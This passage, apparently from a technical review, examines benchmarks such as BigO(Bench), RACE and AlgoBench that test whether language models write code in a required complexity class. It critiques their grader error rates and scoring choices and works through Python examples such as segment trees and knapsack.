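Each of the first two functions is quadratic in the length of its own input, but `pair_sums` turns n numbers into n² numbers, so the chain takes O(n⁴) time and makes a trillion comparisons on 1,000 numbers. A chain can also be faster than its parts suggest. If the first function reduces a text to 26 letter counts, a quadratic second function takes constant time. Fang and colleagues discard every chain that has the same complexity class as its slowest part, since a model could solve it without tracking how the data grow.

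They tested current models on this task and three others: repairing bugs, completing proofs and comparing programs. Every model became less accurate as the chains grew longer. In the sharpest drop on any of the four tasks, the strongest model fell from 94% on single problems to 35% on chains of three. A model's accuracy on single functions is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would grade whole programs.

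A model that grades its own code may also repeat its mistakes when grading. If it treats `queue.pop(0)` as a constant-time operation, it may write a quadratic search and then approve it. Timing the program would expose the mistake because the measured running time doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about Python.

### Deriving and proving a bound

*Static analysis* tries to derive a bound from the code without running it. Its simplest rules are to add the costs of consecutive steps and multiply the cost of a loop's body by the number of repetitions. *AlgoSkill* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) uses rules like these in a system that guides a model through designing an algorithm. Sorting counts as O(n log n), and filling in a table of partial results counts as the number of entries times the number of choices for each. Because the rules apply to the model's plan, which its program may not follow,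 the system also times the program and penalises it if the fitted exponent disagrees with the estimate.

An analyser needs an amortised argument, one about the total number of operations across all steps, to show that `longest_unique` is linear. It can count two operations for each character when it arrives, its insertion and its possible later removal. The size of the set is then the number of removals counted but not yet performed. Amortised resource analysis automates this bookkeeping by searching for such a stored quantity, called a *potential*, that is always large enough to cover the operations in the next step.

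A proof assistant or program verifier can check the same argument. We add a counter, `removals`, that goes up by one whenever the `while` loop removes a character. At the start of each pass through the `for` loop,

removals + len(seen) = characters processed so far.

Both sides are zero at the beginning. Removing a character raises `removals` by one and lowers `len(seen)` by one, so the sum doesn't change. Adding the new character raises both sides by one. The size of a set is never negative, so for a string of any length, there are never more removals than characters.

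Such a proof depends on its assumptions about how long each operation takes. This one assumes that a set operation takes constant time, which is true on average but not when an adversary chooses the keys. A proof that counted `queue.pop(0)` as one step could show that a program takes a linear number of steps even though its running time is quadratic.

A proof can't produce a false-optimal error if the cost assumptions are right and the checker is sound. But a program may still be fast when the search for a proof fails. Chambon and colleagues cite SPEED, a static analyser from 2009, whose developers reported precise bounds for "more than half of the loops that we have seen in practice". A program with three loops needs bounds for all three, so many programs would have been left without a useful bound.

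Models already write annotations for machine-checked proofs about code. In the proof tasks from Fang and colleagues, the model must restore missing loop invariants (statements like the equation above) so that Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, accepts the program. Those proofs concern the program's output. A proof about running time would also need a step counter and a stated limit on it, and the model would have to find the invariant that connects the counter to the limit.

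### What to do with programs the grader cannot judge

Every method so far leaves some programs undecided, and the score depends on how researchers count them. In AlgoSkill, Song and colleagues report the share of programs with optimal running time among those for which the judge reached a definite verdict. With GPT-4o, their full system scored 97.6% (83 of 85) and asking the model directly scored 94.5% (120 of 127). As shares of all 275 problems in the benchmark, the results are 30.2% for the full system and 43.6% for asking directly, which reverses the order.

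Dropping undecided programs favours whichever method has more of its difficult cases dropped, while counting them as failures lowers a method's score because of the grader's limits. Reporting the undecided share separately avoids having to choose between the two.

### How grader error shifts a score

Suppose a share p of a model's correct programs meet the complexity requirement. The grader wrongly rejects a share s of those programs and wrongly accepts a share f of the slow ones. The share it accepts is then

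measured rate = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f.

If 600 of 1,000 correct programs are fast enough, and the grader accepts f = 4% of the slow programs and rejects s = 10% of the fast ones, it accepts 540 fast programs and 16 slow ones. The measured rate is therefore 55.6%, although the true rate is 60%.

The table from Song and colleagues doesn't give f and s directly, because its columns are apparently shares of all 280 programs, but both can be estimated roughly. At least 140 of the programs are slow and at least 80 are fast. The other 60 are model-written and could be either. With six false-optimal errors among 140 to 200 slow programs, f is between 3.0% and 4.3%. With ten false-suboptimal errors among 80 to 140 fast programs, s is between 7.1% and 12.5%. For timing alone, f would be between about 13% and 18%, and s between about 15% and 27%.

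With f = 15% and s = 20%, a timing grader would accept 480 of the 600 fast programs and 60 of the 400 slow ones. Its measured rate of 54.0% is close to the better grader's 55.6%, but it is wrong about 180 programs, compared with about 76 for the better grader. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total, so a plausible overall rate is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

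p = (measured rate − f) / (1 − s − f).

This works only if 1 − s − f is above zero, meaning that the grader accepts fast programs more often than slow ones. The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by this same quantity, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.6 points with the better grader and 6.5 with timing alone.

For a measured rate of 55%, the ranges for the three-check grader imply a true rate between 57% and 62%. That calculation leaves out the 18 uncertain verdicts, which in practice count as rejections. If all 18 were for fast programs, and the sample had only 80 fast programs, s would be 35% and the true rate 84%. The treatment of uncertain programs can therefore affect the estimate more than the grader's known errors do.

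The formula preserves the order of two models only if f and s are the same for both. Suppose 60% of model A's correct programs are fast enough and 70% of model B's are. Model A writes recursive segment trees, and a tag check wrongly rejects 5% of its fast programs. Model B usually writes Fenwick trees, and the check wrongly rejects 30% of its fast programs. With f = 4% for both, A scores 58.6% and B scores 50.2%. Correcting this requires separate error rates for each model, so someone has to check a sample of each model's accepted and rejected programs by hand.

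## Asking models for a named complexity class: BigO(Bench)

Most of the benchmarks described so far do not specify a complexity class in the prompt. A model may therefore produce a slow program only because the prompt did not require a fast one. Specifying the class rules out that explanation.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this early on with RACE, a benchmark that also covers readability and maintainability. Its efficiency part has 101 cases built from LeetCode problems, and each prompt asks for a particular time complexity, space complexity or both. RACE doesn't measure the class of the resulting program. Each case has two standard solutions, one faster and one that uses less memory. If they take T₁ and T₂ seconds on all the tests together, with T₁ the smaller, a program that takes T seconds scores

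100 · (1 − (T − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁)),

cut off at 0 and 100. With standard solutions that take 2 and 10 seconds, a program that takes 4 seconds scores 75. Like the speed ratios of other benchmarks, the score can't separate a worse class from a larger constant factor. The formula for memory seems to contain a misprint, because as written it gives full marks to a program that uses as much memory as the worse solution.

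OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest time score of the 28 models, 60.3, measured on a random 30% of the cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.8 and GPT-4o 44.0. All of these models date from 2024.

### Three tasks and three scores

BigO(Bench) checks the complexity class itself, using the curve-fitting grader that Chambon and colleagues built. They ran the grader on 1,190,250 human Python solutions to 3,105 problems, nearly all from programming contests, to find which classes the accepted solutions to each problem fall into. The time test set has 311 problems that people solved in at least two classes, with one example solution per class and 640 solutions in total. The memory test set is about the same size.

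BigO(Bench) has three tasks. In the first, the model names the complexity class of an existing solution, as in the test of models as graders. In the second, it writes a solution in a class given in the prompt. In the third, the prompt also instructs the model to make the program as fast as possible within that class, and the benchmark ranks the result against human solutions.

In the second task, which matters most here, the model makes 20 attempts for every class of every problem. An attempt succeeds if the program passes the tests and the grader assigns it exactly the requested class. A program therefore fails if it is faster or slower than requested, whereas a complexity requirement is usually only an upper limit.

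Suppose people have solved a problem in O(n) and in O(n²), and a model succeeds on 12 of 20 attempts at the first and 3 of 20 at the second. The benchmark reports three scores:

- *Pass@1* averages the success rates over the classes, giving (60% + 15%)/2 = 37.5%.
- *Best@1* counts only the fastest class, giving 60%.
- *All@1* pairs up the attempts and counts a pair only if both succeed. If the attempts are independent, that happens about 9% of the time.

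Each score is then averaged over all the problems.

Best@1 is the most informative metric for programs that are too slow. Its prompts specify the fastest complexity class anyone is known to have used, so a correct program in a different class is usually slower. Best@1 is therefore close to a joint rate, the share of all attempts that are both correct and fast enough. All@1 also requires the model to write a deliberately slower program on request, which few users would want.

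Like any stated complexity requirement, however, Best@1 can fail code that a contest judge would accept, because even the slower complexity classes in the test set come from solutions that passed the tests.

### What the models scored

The table gives results for time, in percent. The "correct" column counts programs that pass the tests, whatever their class.

| Model | Correct | Requested class (Pass@1) | Fastest class (Best@1) | Every class (All@1) |
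|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0 | 33.5 | 51.8 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1 | 29.2 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, class named | 29.6 | 14.2 | 20.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no class named | 30.3 | 12.1 | 19.0 | 0.9 |

The first three are *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Nemotron-Ultra, from Nvidia, wrote a correct program four times in five, and a correct program in the fastest class about half the time. The results for memory were a little lower, with Nemotron-Ultra scoring 45.3 on Best@1 and 5.6 on All@1.

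The result depends heavily on which score is used. In their introduction, Chambon and colleagues contrast DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of above 70% on contest problems with 4.8% "when tasked with generating solutions under specific complexity constraints". The 4.8% is All@1. The same model scored 46.5% on the fastest class alone, so the 4.8% is not the rate at which models manage to write efficient code. Meta's *BigO(Bench) Leaderboard* ranks models by Pass@1, which is less extreme but still gives roughly half its weight to requests for slower programs.

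All@1 is low mainly because models rarely meet requests for the slower classes. Nemotron-Ultra met 51.8% of requests for the fastest class and 15.6% of requests for the others. Multiplying the two gives 8.1%, not far from its actual All@1 of 6.1%. If it met requests for slower programs twice as often, its All@1 would roughly double, even if it got no better at avoiding slow programs.

The last two rows compare one model with and without a named class. For time, Best@1 was 19.0 without a named class and 20.3 with one, a difference that could easily be chance with 311 problems. For memory, it went from 17.8 to 17.2. So this 2024 model wrote efficient programs about as often without being asked. All@1 rose from 0.9 to 3.1, which suggests that the request had some effect when it named a slower class. There is no such comparison for the stronger models, which may respond quite differently.

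More attempts help a good deal. With ten tries at the fastest class, Nemotron-Ultra succeeded at least once 71.5% of the time. To benefit, a user would need a way to identify a fast program among the ten.

In the ranking task, the grader takes the best of a model's 20 attempts and compares its fitted constant factor with those of human solutions in the same class. On the problems that six of the stronger models could all solve, their best programs beat between 71% and 80% of the human ones. These results are less impressive than the percentages suggest because they compare the best of 20 attempts with individual human submissions, and only on the easier problems.

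### Correct programs in the wrong class

In an appendix, Chambon and colleagues split the attempts by whether the program was correct and whether it had the requested class. The four outcomes are almost the same as for the pair sum, except that a program can now also be in the wrong class because it is too fast. Over all requests, 33.2% of Nemotron-Ultra's attempts were correct and in the right class, 46.8% were correct but in the wrong class, 6.2% were incorrect but in the right class, and 13.8% were incorrect and in the wrong class. For Codestral 22B, a much weaker model, the figures were 10.4%, 12.9%, 29.5% and 47.3%, in the same order.

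Nemotron-Ultra's correct programs, counting both those with the right complexity class and those with the wrong one, add up to 80.0%, the same as its correctness score in the main table. The other models' figures match almost as closely. The "correct" column therefore seems to describe the same programs graded on the tests alone, and the fall from 80.0% to 33.5% comes entirely from correct programs with the wrong complexity class.

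The appendix also splits the results by whether the prompt asked for the fastest class. These results are enough to calculate the share of correct programs that were in the fastest class when the prompt asked for it.

| Model | Correct | Correct and in the fastest class | Share of correct programs in the fastest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80% | 51.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70% | 46.5% | 67% |
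| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 43.5% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60% | 27.0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 43% | 27.6% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 17.6% | 47% |
| Codestral 22B | 24% | 14.9% | 63% |

Across the 12 models in the appendix, the joint rate ranges from 14.9% to 51.8%, while the conditional rate stays between 45% and 67%. Most of the difference in Best@1 between the best and worst models therefore comes from how often they write correct programs. Codestral's correct programs were in the fastest class about as often as Nemotron-Ultra's. That doesn't mean Codestral is equally good at choosing algorithms because, as Chambon and colleagues point out, a weak model faces the complexity requirement only on the problems it can solve, which are the easy ones.

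Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 show why both rates are useful. Their Best@1 scores are nearly identical, at 27.0 and 27.6, but Maverick wrote far more correct programs. More than half of those missed the fastest class, whereas DeepSeek-Coder-V2 failed mainly by writing incorrect programs.

### Programs that fail for being too fast

When the prompt asked for a slower complexity class, Nemotron-Ultra still wrote correct programs about 80% of the time, but only a fifth of them were in the requested class. All 12 models did worse on the slower classes than on the fastest one. This seems odd at first, because people usually find the slower solution easier to write.

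One failure explains a lot of it. The problem gives up to 300,000 segments on a number line, and the program must remove one so that the part shared by all the rest is as long as possible. One human solution sorts the endpoints, which takes O(n log n) time. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B for a program in that class. It wrote a longer version of this:

```python
def longest_overlap(segments):
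    before = [(0, 10**9)]
    for l, r in segments:
        L, R = before[-1]
        before.append((max(L, l), min(R, r)))
    L2, R2, best = 0, 10**9, 0
    for i in range(len(segments) - 1, -1, -1):
        L, R = before[i]
        best = max(best, min(R, R2) - max(L, L2))
        l, r = segments[i]
        L2, R2 = max(L2, l), min(R2, r)
    return best
```

The list `before` holds the overlap of all the segments up to each point, and the second loop combines it with the overlap of all the segments after that point. The program doesn't need to sort the segments, so it takes O(n) time. It passed the tests, and the grader correctly measured it as linear, but it counted as a failure because the prompt had asked for a different complexity class.

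The model's reasoning began by ruling out quadratic methods and stating that it needed an O(n log n) solution. It ended by noting that the program was O(n) and calling this acceptable for 300,000 segments. The model thus treated the requested complexity as an upper limit. That is correct by the definition of O, since every O(n) program is also O(n log n), and most programmers would be pleased with the result.

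Most failed attempts at the slower classes missed in this way. The grader measured a faster class than requested in 61% to 94% of them, depending on the model, and a slower class in only 0.4% to 12%. Some of the programs measured as faster may have crashed, because the grader records an immediate crash as O(1). Crashes can't explain much of this result for the strongest models, since most of their failed attempts were working programs.

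Chambon and colleagues argue that a model could easily "cheat" by adding a pointless sort to a linear program, and they take its failure to do so as a sign of poor understanding. But the trick might not work, because Python's built-in sort is fast compared with a loop written in Python. A grader that fits curves could still classify the total running time as linear.

Results from a reworded prompt also suggest that models treat the requested class as an upper limit. Big-Theta, unlike big-O, rules out faster programs. When the prompt used big-Theta, the All@1 of the reasoning model QwQ 32B rose from 8.3 to 11.7 (the accompanying text puts the starting score at 9.6), while its Best@1 barely changed, from 37.8 to 37.3. The clearer wording apparently helped with the slower classes, where the ambiguity lowers scores. It did not help Llama 3.3 70B, whose All@1 went from 2.1 to 1.8, so ambiguity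 probably explains only part of the low All@1 scores.

### Were the models never rewarded for it?

Chambon and colleagues suggest a different cause. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for programs that pass tests. The researchers suppose that this training never rewards a model for writing a program in a named complexity class. If so, the models learned to solve contest problems without learning to control how their solutions scale, even though their training data probably included solutions in every class.

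The results for the slower classes fit this quite well. Llama 4 Maverick, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote fewer correct programs than DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B but had a slightly higher All@1 (5.3 against 4.8). Contest tests with a time limit would also reward only fast programs, so a model trained on them should err toward fast programs, as these models do. The results for the fastest class fit less well, because DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B beat Maverick there by almost 20 points.

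Knowing about complexity doesn't seem to be enough for a model to write code of a requested class. For each model, BigO(Bench) compared how often it could name the class of a human solution with how often it could write a program of that class for the same problem. The correlations were all between 0.04 and 0.26. Noise in the labels lowers these correlations, so the true ones are probably somewhat higher, but they would have to be much higher for ignorance of complexity to be the main problem.

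Grading errors are a more serious rival explanation, at least for the fastest class. When the researchers simulated random errors in 15% of the verdicts, close to the grader's 16% rate of disagreement with the human reviewer, every model's Pass@1 fell by about 14.5% of its value. If real errors had the same effect, Nemotron-Ultra's true Best@1 would be about 61, and 76% of its correct programs would be in the fastest class instead of 65%.

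The requested class also comes from the grader, so some prompts may ask for a class that no correct solution has. If the grader misjudged the requested class in 16% of cases and, independently, the model's program in 16%, a perfect model would score only about 71%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because BigO(Bench) excludes classes that few of a problem's solutions belonged to, and because a misreading does no harm when it affects the human and model programs alike. Still, a sizeable part of the apparent shortfall on the fastest class may come from grader errors. Random errors can't explain why Nemotron-Ultra's success rate fell from 51.8% to 15.6% on the slower classes, since they should affect both kinds of request about equally.

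The models very likely saw the test problems during training (*contamination*), because the problems and their solutions come from CodeContests, which has been public since 2022. Contamination should inflate the scores, so it can't explain why they are low overall, and models may well do worse on new problems. But it could explain the preference for fast programs, if a model remembers a popular solution and repeats it regardless of the complexity class requested.

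Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they deliberately trained a small model, StarCoderBase-7B, on the problems they would test it with. After ten passes through the data, it solved 97.8% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 7.2% for a version trained on other data. But it became much worse at following instructions about how to write the code. The share of its programs with the kind of comments the prompt asked for fell from 47% to 2.4% after a single pass. Even models not trained this way tended to stick to the usual Python style when told to use another. Code Llama and WizardCoder, for instance, followed a request for camel-case names (`likeThis`) less than 30% of the time. Models evidently ignore unusual requests about style as well as about complexity classes.

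All of BigO(Bench)'s programs are in Python, where a harmless-looking call such as `queue.pop(0)` can put a sound algorithm in a worse complexity class. Such calls may have caused some of the misses, and a C++ version of the benchmark could give different results.

The models are also old. The newest in the table, Nemotron-Ultra and Qwen3, date from spring 2025, and current models are far better at contest problems. Meta's *Can LLMs Generate Code with Controlled Time and Space Complexity?* describes the first version of the benchmark, in which the highest All@1 was 4.8% for time and 3.4% for memory. Adding newer models raised these to 6.5% and 5.6%, and raised the highest Best@1 for time from 46.5% to 51.8%. A model that writes correct programs more often will score higher on all of these measures even if its choice of algorithm is no better, so the conditional rate will be a better measure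 of whether newer models choose better algorithms.

### Training on examples

Chambon and colleagues also tried to teach the skill directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on 20,000 human solutions to 2,000 other problems, with ten examples for each class of each problem. They went through the data ten times. They trained one version to write programs in a named time class and another to name the class of a given program.

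| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct | Requested class (Pass@1) | Fastest class (Best@1) | Every class (All@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.6 | 14.2 | 20.3 | 3.1 |
| Trained to write in a named class | 23.2 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Trained to name the class | 27.4 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 2.9 |

Training the model to write programs in a requested complexity class made it worse on every measure. It wrote fewer correct programs, and the share of those that were in the requested class fell from 48% to 43%. Training it to name a program's complexity class raised All@1 on that task slightly, from 33.8 to 36.5, but did not help it write programs in a requested class.

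The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't capture this sort of reasoning. But the drop in correctness could simply mean that ten passes over a fairly small set of human contest code damaged the model's general ability to program. The experiment also doesn't test their idea about rewards. Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate solutions that happen to have the right class, but never penalises it when its own program has the wrong one. Rewarding the model for programs that pass the tests and have the requested class would be a more direct test, which they did not try in this study.

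## Changing a problem so that the old algorithm is too slow: AlgoBench

BigO(Bench) specifies a complexity class but leaves the problem unchanged, so a model can repeat a memorized solution. AlgoBench, which Song and colleagues released in July 2026, instead takes a contest problem with a known solution and alters it until that solution fails. Its basic prompt doesn't specify a complexity class, so the model has to work out from the new problem that it needs a different algorithm.

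### From prefix sums to a lazy segment tree

In one source problem, the program must compute the sums of up to 100,000 ranges in a fixed list of up to 100,000 numbers. The usual solution first computes *prefix sums*, the running totals from the start of the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the prefix sums are 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, so the sum of the second to fourth numbers is 9 − 3 = 6. Each range sum takes one subtraction, so the solution runs in O(n + Q) time for n numbers and Q ranges.

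The variant allows 200,000 numbers and 200,000 operations. Each operation either adds x to every number in a range or returns the largest number in a range. Prefix sums don't help, because subtracting one prefix's maximum from another's doesn't give the maximum of the numbers between them. In the list 9, 1, 4, the maximum is 9 for both the first number alone and all three numbers, so these maxima don't determine the largest of the last two.

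A loop over the range gives correct answers, but 200,000 operations on ranges of up to 200,000 numbers can take 40 billion steps. The target is O((n + Q) log n), which a lazy segment tree achieves. Here the tree's blocks are the halves, quarters and so on of the list, and it stores the largest number in each. As Gehr, in *Lazy Segment Trees (Recursive)*, explains, an update to a whole block can wait until the program next has to look inside that block:

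```python
class RangeMax:
    def __init__(self, size):          # size must be a power of two
        self.size = size
        self.top = [0] * (2 * size)    # largest number in each block
        self.owed = [0] * (2 * size)   # additions not yet passed down

    def add(self, left, right, x, i=1, lo=0, hi=None):
        hi = self.size - 1 if hi is None else hi
        if right < lo or hi < left:
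            return float("-inf")
        if left <= lo and hi <= right:
            self.top[i] += x
            self.owed[i] += x
            return self.top[i]
        for child in (2 * i, 2 * i + 1):
            self.top[child] += self.owed[i]
            self.owed[child] += self.owed[i]
        self.owed[i] = 0
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        result = max(self.add(left, right, x, 2 * i, lo, mid),
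                     self.add(left, right, x, 2 * i + 1, mid + 1, hi))
        self.top[i] = max(self.top[2 * i], self.top[2 * i + 1])
        return result
```

The list starts as all zeros, with positions counted from 0. `add` adds x to a range and returns the largest number in it, so the program can look up a range's largest number by adding zero. In a list of eight numbers, `add(0, 5, 7)` records a 7 for the block 0–3 and another for the block 4–5, without updating the numbers individually. If the program later needs the largest number in positions 2 to 4, it passes the first 7 down to the blocks 0–1 and 2–3, and the second to positions 4 and 5. An operation visits at most four blocks at each level of the tree, or fewer than 80 in total for a list of 200,000 numbers.

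### Ten kinds of change and four checks

Song and colleagues started from 300 problems and used ten kinds of change. *Constraint scaling* raises the input limit until, say, a quadratic algorithm no longer finishes in time. *Static-to-dynamic* conversion adds updates between the queries, as in the example. Other changes replace the quantity to optimise, link choices that used to be independent, or add a condition that defeats a *greedy* algorithm, one that always takes whatever looks best at the moment. A language model wrote the new problem statements, 1,212 in all, and each had to pass four checks:

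1. The original solution must fail on the new problem, by giving a wrong answer or by exceeding the time or memory limit. This left 865 candidates.
2. A new reference solution must agree with a brute-force program on at least 1,000 small random inputs. This left 726.
3. The text must not be too similar to the source, and the algorithm or its complexity must have changed. This left 639.
4. The three-layer grader must confirm that the new reference solution meets its time and memory targets. This left 598.

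The first check reduces the share of variants that the old solution passes from 38.7% to 3.2%, although it should have reduced it to zero.

An old solution can fail on a variant because it gives wrong answers rather than because it is slow. The prefix-sum program, for example, gives wrong answers to its variant even on a list of three numbers. Only constraint scaling, which produced 138 of the 598 variants, reliably leaves the old algorithm correct but too slow. AlgoBench therefore tests whether models can adapt to a changed problem, and avoiding slow algorithms is only part of that.

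### Four new scores

*OptT* measures correctness and efficiency jointly, as the share of all submissions that are correct and pass the grader's time checks, including its check for the expected algorithm.

*OptS* is defined as the share of time-optimal programs that also meet the memory target, but the published figures don't fit this definition. GPT-5.4 scores 54.1% on both OptT and OptS, and Song and colleagues treat equal scores as a sign that every time-optimal program also met the memory target. Under their definition, OptS would then be 100%, so the reported OptS is apparently another joint rate.

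*TrapRate* is the share of incorrect submissions that reuse the source problem's algorithm. *GapT* compares how fast running time grows with how fast it should grow. If program i has a fitted exponent aᵢ and a target exponent tᵢ, then over M programs

GapT = exp((1/M) · Σ log(aᵢ/tᵢ)),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the geometric mean of the ratios. If the target is linear and a model writes one linear program and one quadratic one, GapT is √2, or about 1.41. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. A quadratic program for a linear target and a linear program for a quadratic target give a GapT of exactly 1, which looks perfect.

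For GPT-4o, GapT was between 1.17 and 1.35, depending on the kind of change. Song and colleagues conclude that correct programs can still be too slow, but they define GapT over all evaluated submissions, including incorrect ones.

### Results by model

The table gives results for the basic prompt, in percent.

| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, changed | OptT, original | OptT, changed | TrapRate, changed |
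|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 | 44.3 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 50.0 | 72.7 | 63.6 | 19.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 59.1 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 45.0 | 81.8 | 54.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 | 72.7 | 80.0 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3 | 55.8 | 85.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 60.9 | 12.8 |

Pass@1 fell by 31.6 points on average for the first five models and by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest models in the study. Newer versions have since replaced both.

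For the constraint-scaling problems, Song and colleagues also raised the input limit N in six steps from 2,000 to 200,000. Pass@1 fell most between 10,000 and 50,000. A quadratic program takes 100 million steps when N is 10,000 and 2.5 billion when N is 50,000. At a billion steps per second, that is 0.1 and 2.5 seconds, so we would expect a drop in this range if many of the programs were quadratic. Exactly where the drop occurs depends on the time limit, and the prompts ask for Python, which runs slower than a billion steps per second.

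TrapRate rose with N. Song and colleagues infer that tighter constraints make models more likely to fall back on the old algorithm, but a simpler explanation is that a model may write the same quadratic program at every limit. That program passes at N = 2,000, so it isn't counted in TrapRate, but at N = 200,000 it times out and is counted as reuse of the old algorithm.

OptT stayed 4 to 7 points below pass@1 throughout the sweep. If the target had been O(N log N) at every step, the gap should have been widest at small N, where quadratic programs still pass the tests but miss the target. The target was therefore presumably looser at small N.

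Song and colleagues manually sorted 400 failed GPT-4o submissions by cause. Of these, 42.3% reused the old solution, 21.8% took a relevant approach that was too slow, and 9.0% had ordinary programming bugs. The share of slow programs may be higher than 21.8%, because some of the reused solutions were presumably slow rather than wrong. But the tests caught all 400 programs, so none of them is a slow positive.

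### The drops in OptT

Average OptT was 20.1 points lower on the changed problems than on the originals for the five older models, and 24.0 points lower for the two newer ones. OptT would also fall if every passing program were optimal and models solved fewer of the changed problems. The drops therefore don't establish Song and colleagues' claim that some programs pass the tests but miss the required complexity.

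To find slow programs among the passing ones, we need to compare OptT with pass@1 on the same problems, but we can't do this with the table. On the changed problems, OptT is higher than pass@1 for five of the seven models. A program has to be correct to count towards OptT, so this would be impossible if both were shares of the same submissions.

The mistake seems to be that the table puts results from two sets of problems side by side. GPT-4o's pass@1 of 50.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's of 55.8% correspond to 26 and 29 problems out of 52, while an OptT of 63.6% corresponds to 7 out of 11. This may not explain Claude Opus 4.5's result, because Song and colleagues say they tested the two newer models on 52 problems each. Its OptT might count a problem as solved if any of five attempts was optimal, though that doesn't match the definition of OptT.

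Song and colleagues also compare OptT with pass@5. They report gaps ranging from 9.1 points, for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, to 26.7 points, for GPT-5.4. But their table gives gaps of 19.1 points for Opus 4.5 (80.0 − 60.9) and 12.6 points for GPT-5.4 (66.7 − 54.1), which makes Claude Haiku 4.5's gap of 22.7 points the largest.

Even the corrected gaps are a poor measure of efficiency if OptT is a share of submissions. Suppose a model succeeds on half its attempts at every problem, and all of its correct programs are optimal. Its OptT is 50% and its pass@5 is about 97%, a gap of 47 points, although the model never wrote a correct program that was too slow.

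### GT003, a fast program with wrong answers

Song and colleagues' main example of the difference between passing and being optimal is GT003, a *0-1 knapsack* problem in which a program must choose whole items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Every sampled program passed the tests, giving a pass@1 of 100%, but OptT was zero. They all used a greedy rule that takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first.

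```python
def greedy(items, capacity):
    total = 0
    ranked = sorted(items, key=lambda t: t[0] / t[1], reverse=True)
    for value, weight in ranked:
        if weight <= capacity:
            capacity -= weight
            total += value
    return total

def exact(items, capacity):
    best = [0] * (capacity + 1)
    for value, weight in items:
        for c in range(capacity, weight - 1, -1):
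            best[c] = max(best[c], best[c - weight] + value)
    return best[capacity]
```

A small example from UC Davis lecture slides shows why the greedy rule fails. Three items have values of 6, 10 and 12 and weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the weight limit is 5. The greedy program takes the first two items, worth 16, and has no room for the third. The best choice is the second and third items, worth 22.

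The greedy program is fast but incorrect, which makes it a false positive. It sorts n items and goes through them once, which takes O(n log n) time. The correct method is *dynamic programming*, which builds up the answer from smaller problems. Bowdoin College's *Dynamic Programming* gives its running time as O(n·W) for a weight limit of W. With 1,000 items and a limit of 100,000, that is 100 million steps, compared with about 10,000 for the greedy program's sort.

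Song and colleagues recognise that the greedy rule is invalid and call GT003 "an algorithm-selection failure". They still present it as evidence for complexity-aware scoring, but it needed better functional tests. A test with three items would have caught the mistake without a stress test or complexity grader. The brute-force program from the second check could have supplied the correct answers for many such tests.

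GT003 also has a large effect on the results because it is one of only 11 problems on which Song and colleagues fully verified the five older models. GPT-4o passed 8 of these problems and solved 7 optimally, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 7 and solved 6 optimally. GT003 alone accounts for both gaps, so there is no sign that either model wrote a correct program that was too slow.

### What 11 problems can show

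The paper describes its main experiments as covering 420 variants from four kinds of change, but the four largest kinds add up to only 398. In any case, many of the comparisons between models use only the 11 fully verified problems.

With 11 problems, each is worth 9.1 percentage points. A model that solves 7 scores 63.6%, but the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 35% to 85%. This is a *Wilson interval*, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends it or a Bayesian interval, because the usual error bars misstate the uncertainty when there are few questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations with 15 items in which the Wilson interval contained the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the bootstrap,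 a common alternative that repeatedly resamples the data.

The results for different kinds of change show how unreliable such small samples are. In a larger run with GPT-4o, static-to-dynamic problems were the hardest of four kinds, with a pass@1 of 31.3%. The set of 11 problems included only three of them, and there they were the easiest kind, with three of the five models solving all three.

### Reasoning, retrieval and hints

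Song and colleagues also tested other prompts. One asked the model to reason step by step before writing code, and another, *retrieval*, showed it the source problem and its old solution, with a warning not to copy. They report large gains for some models, including a rise from 44.3% to 81.8% for GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step reasoning. However, several of these comparisons again compare a score on 52 problems with a score on 11. The paper also reports in one place that reasoning raised GPT-4o's pass@1 from 50.0% to 54.5%, and in another that reasoning lowered it by 18.2 points.

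Using only the scores that fit the 11-problem set gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Source problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 7 | 6 |
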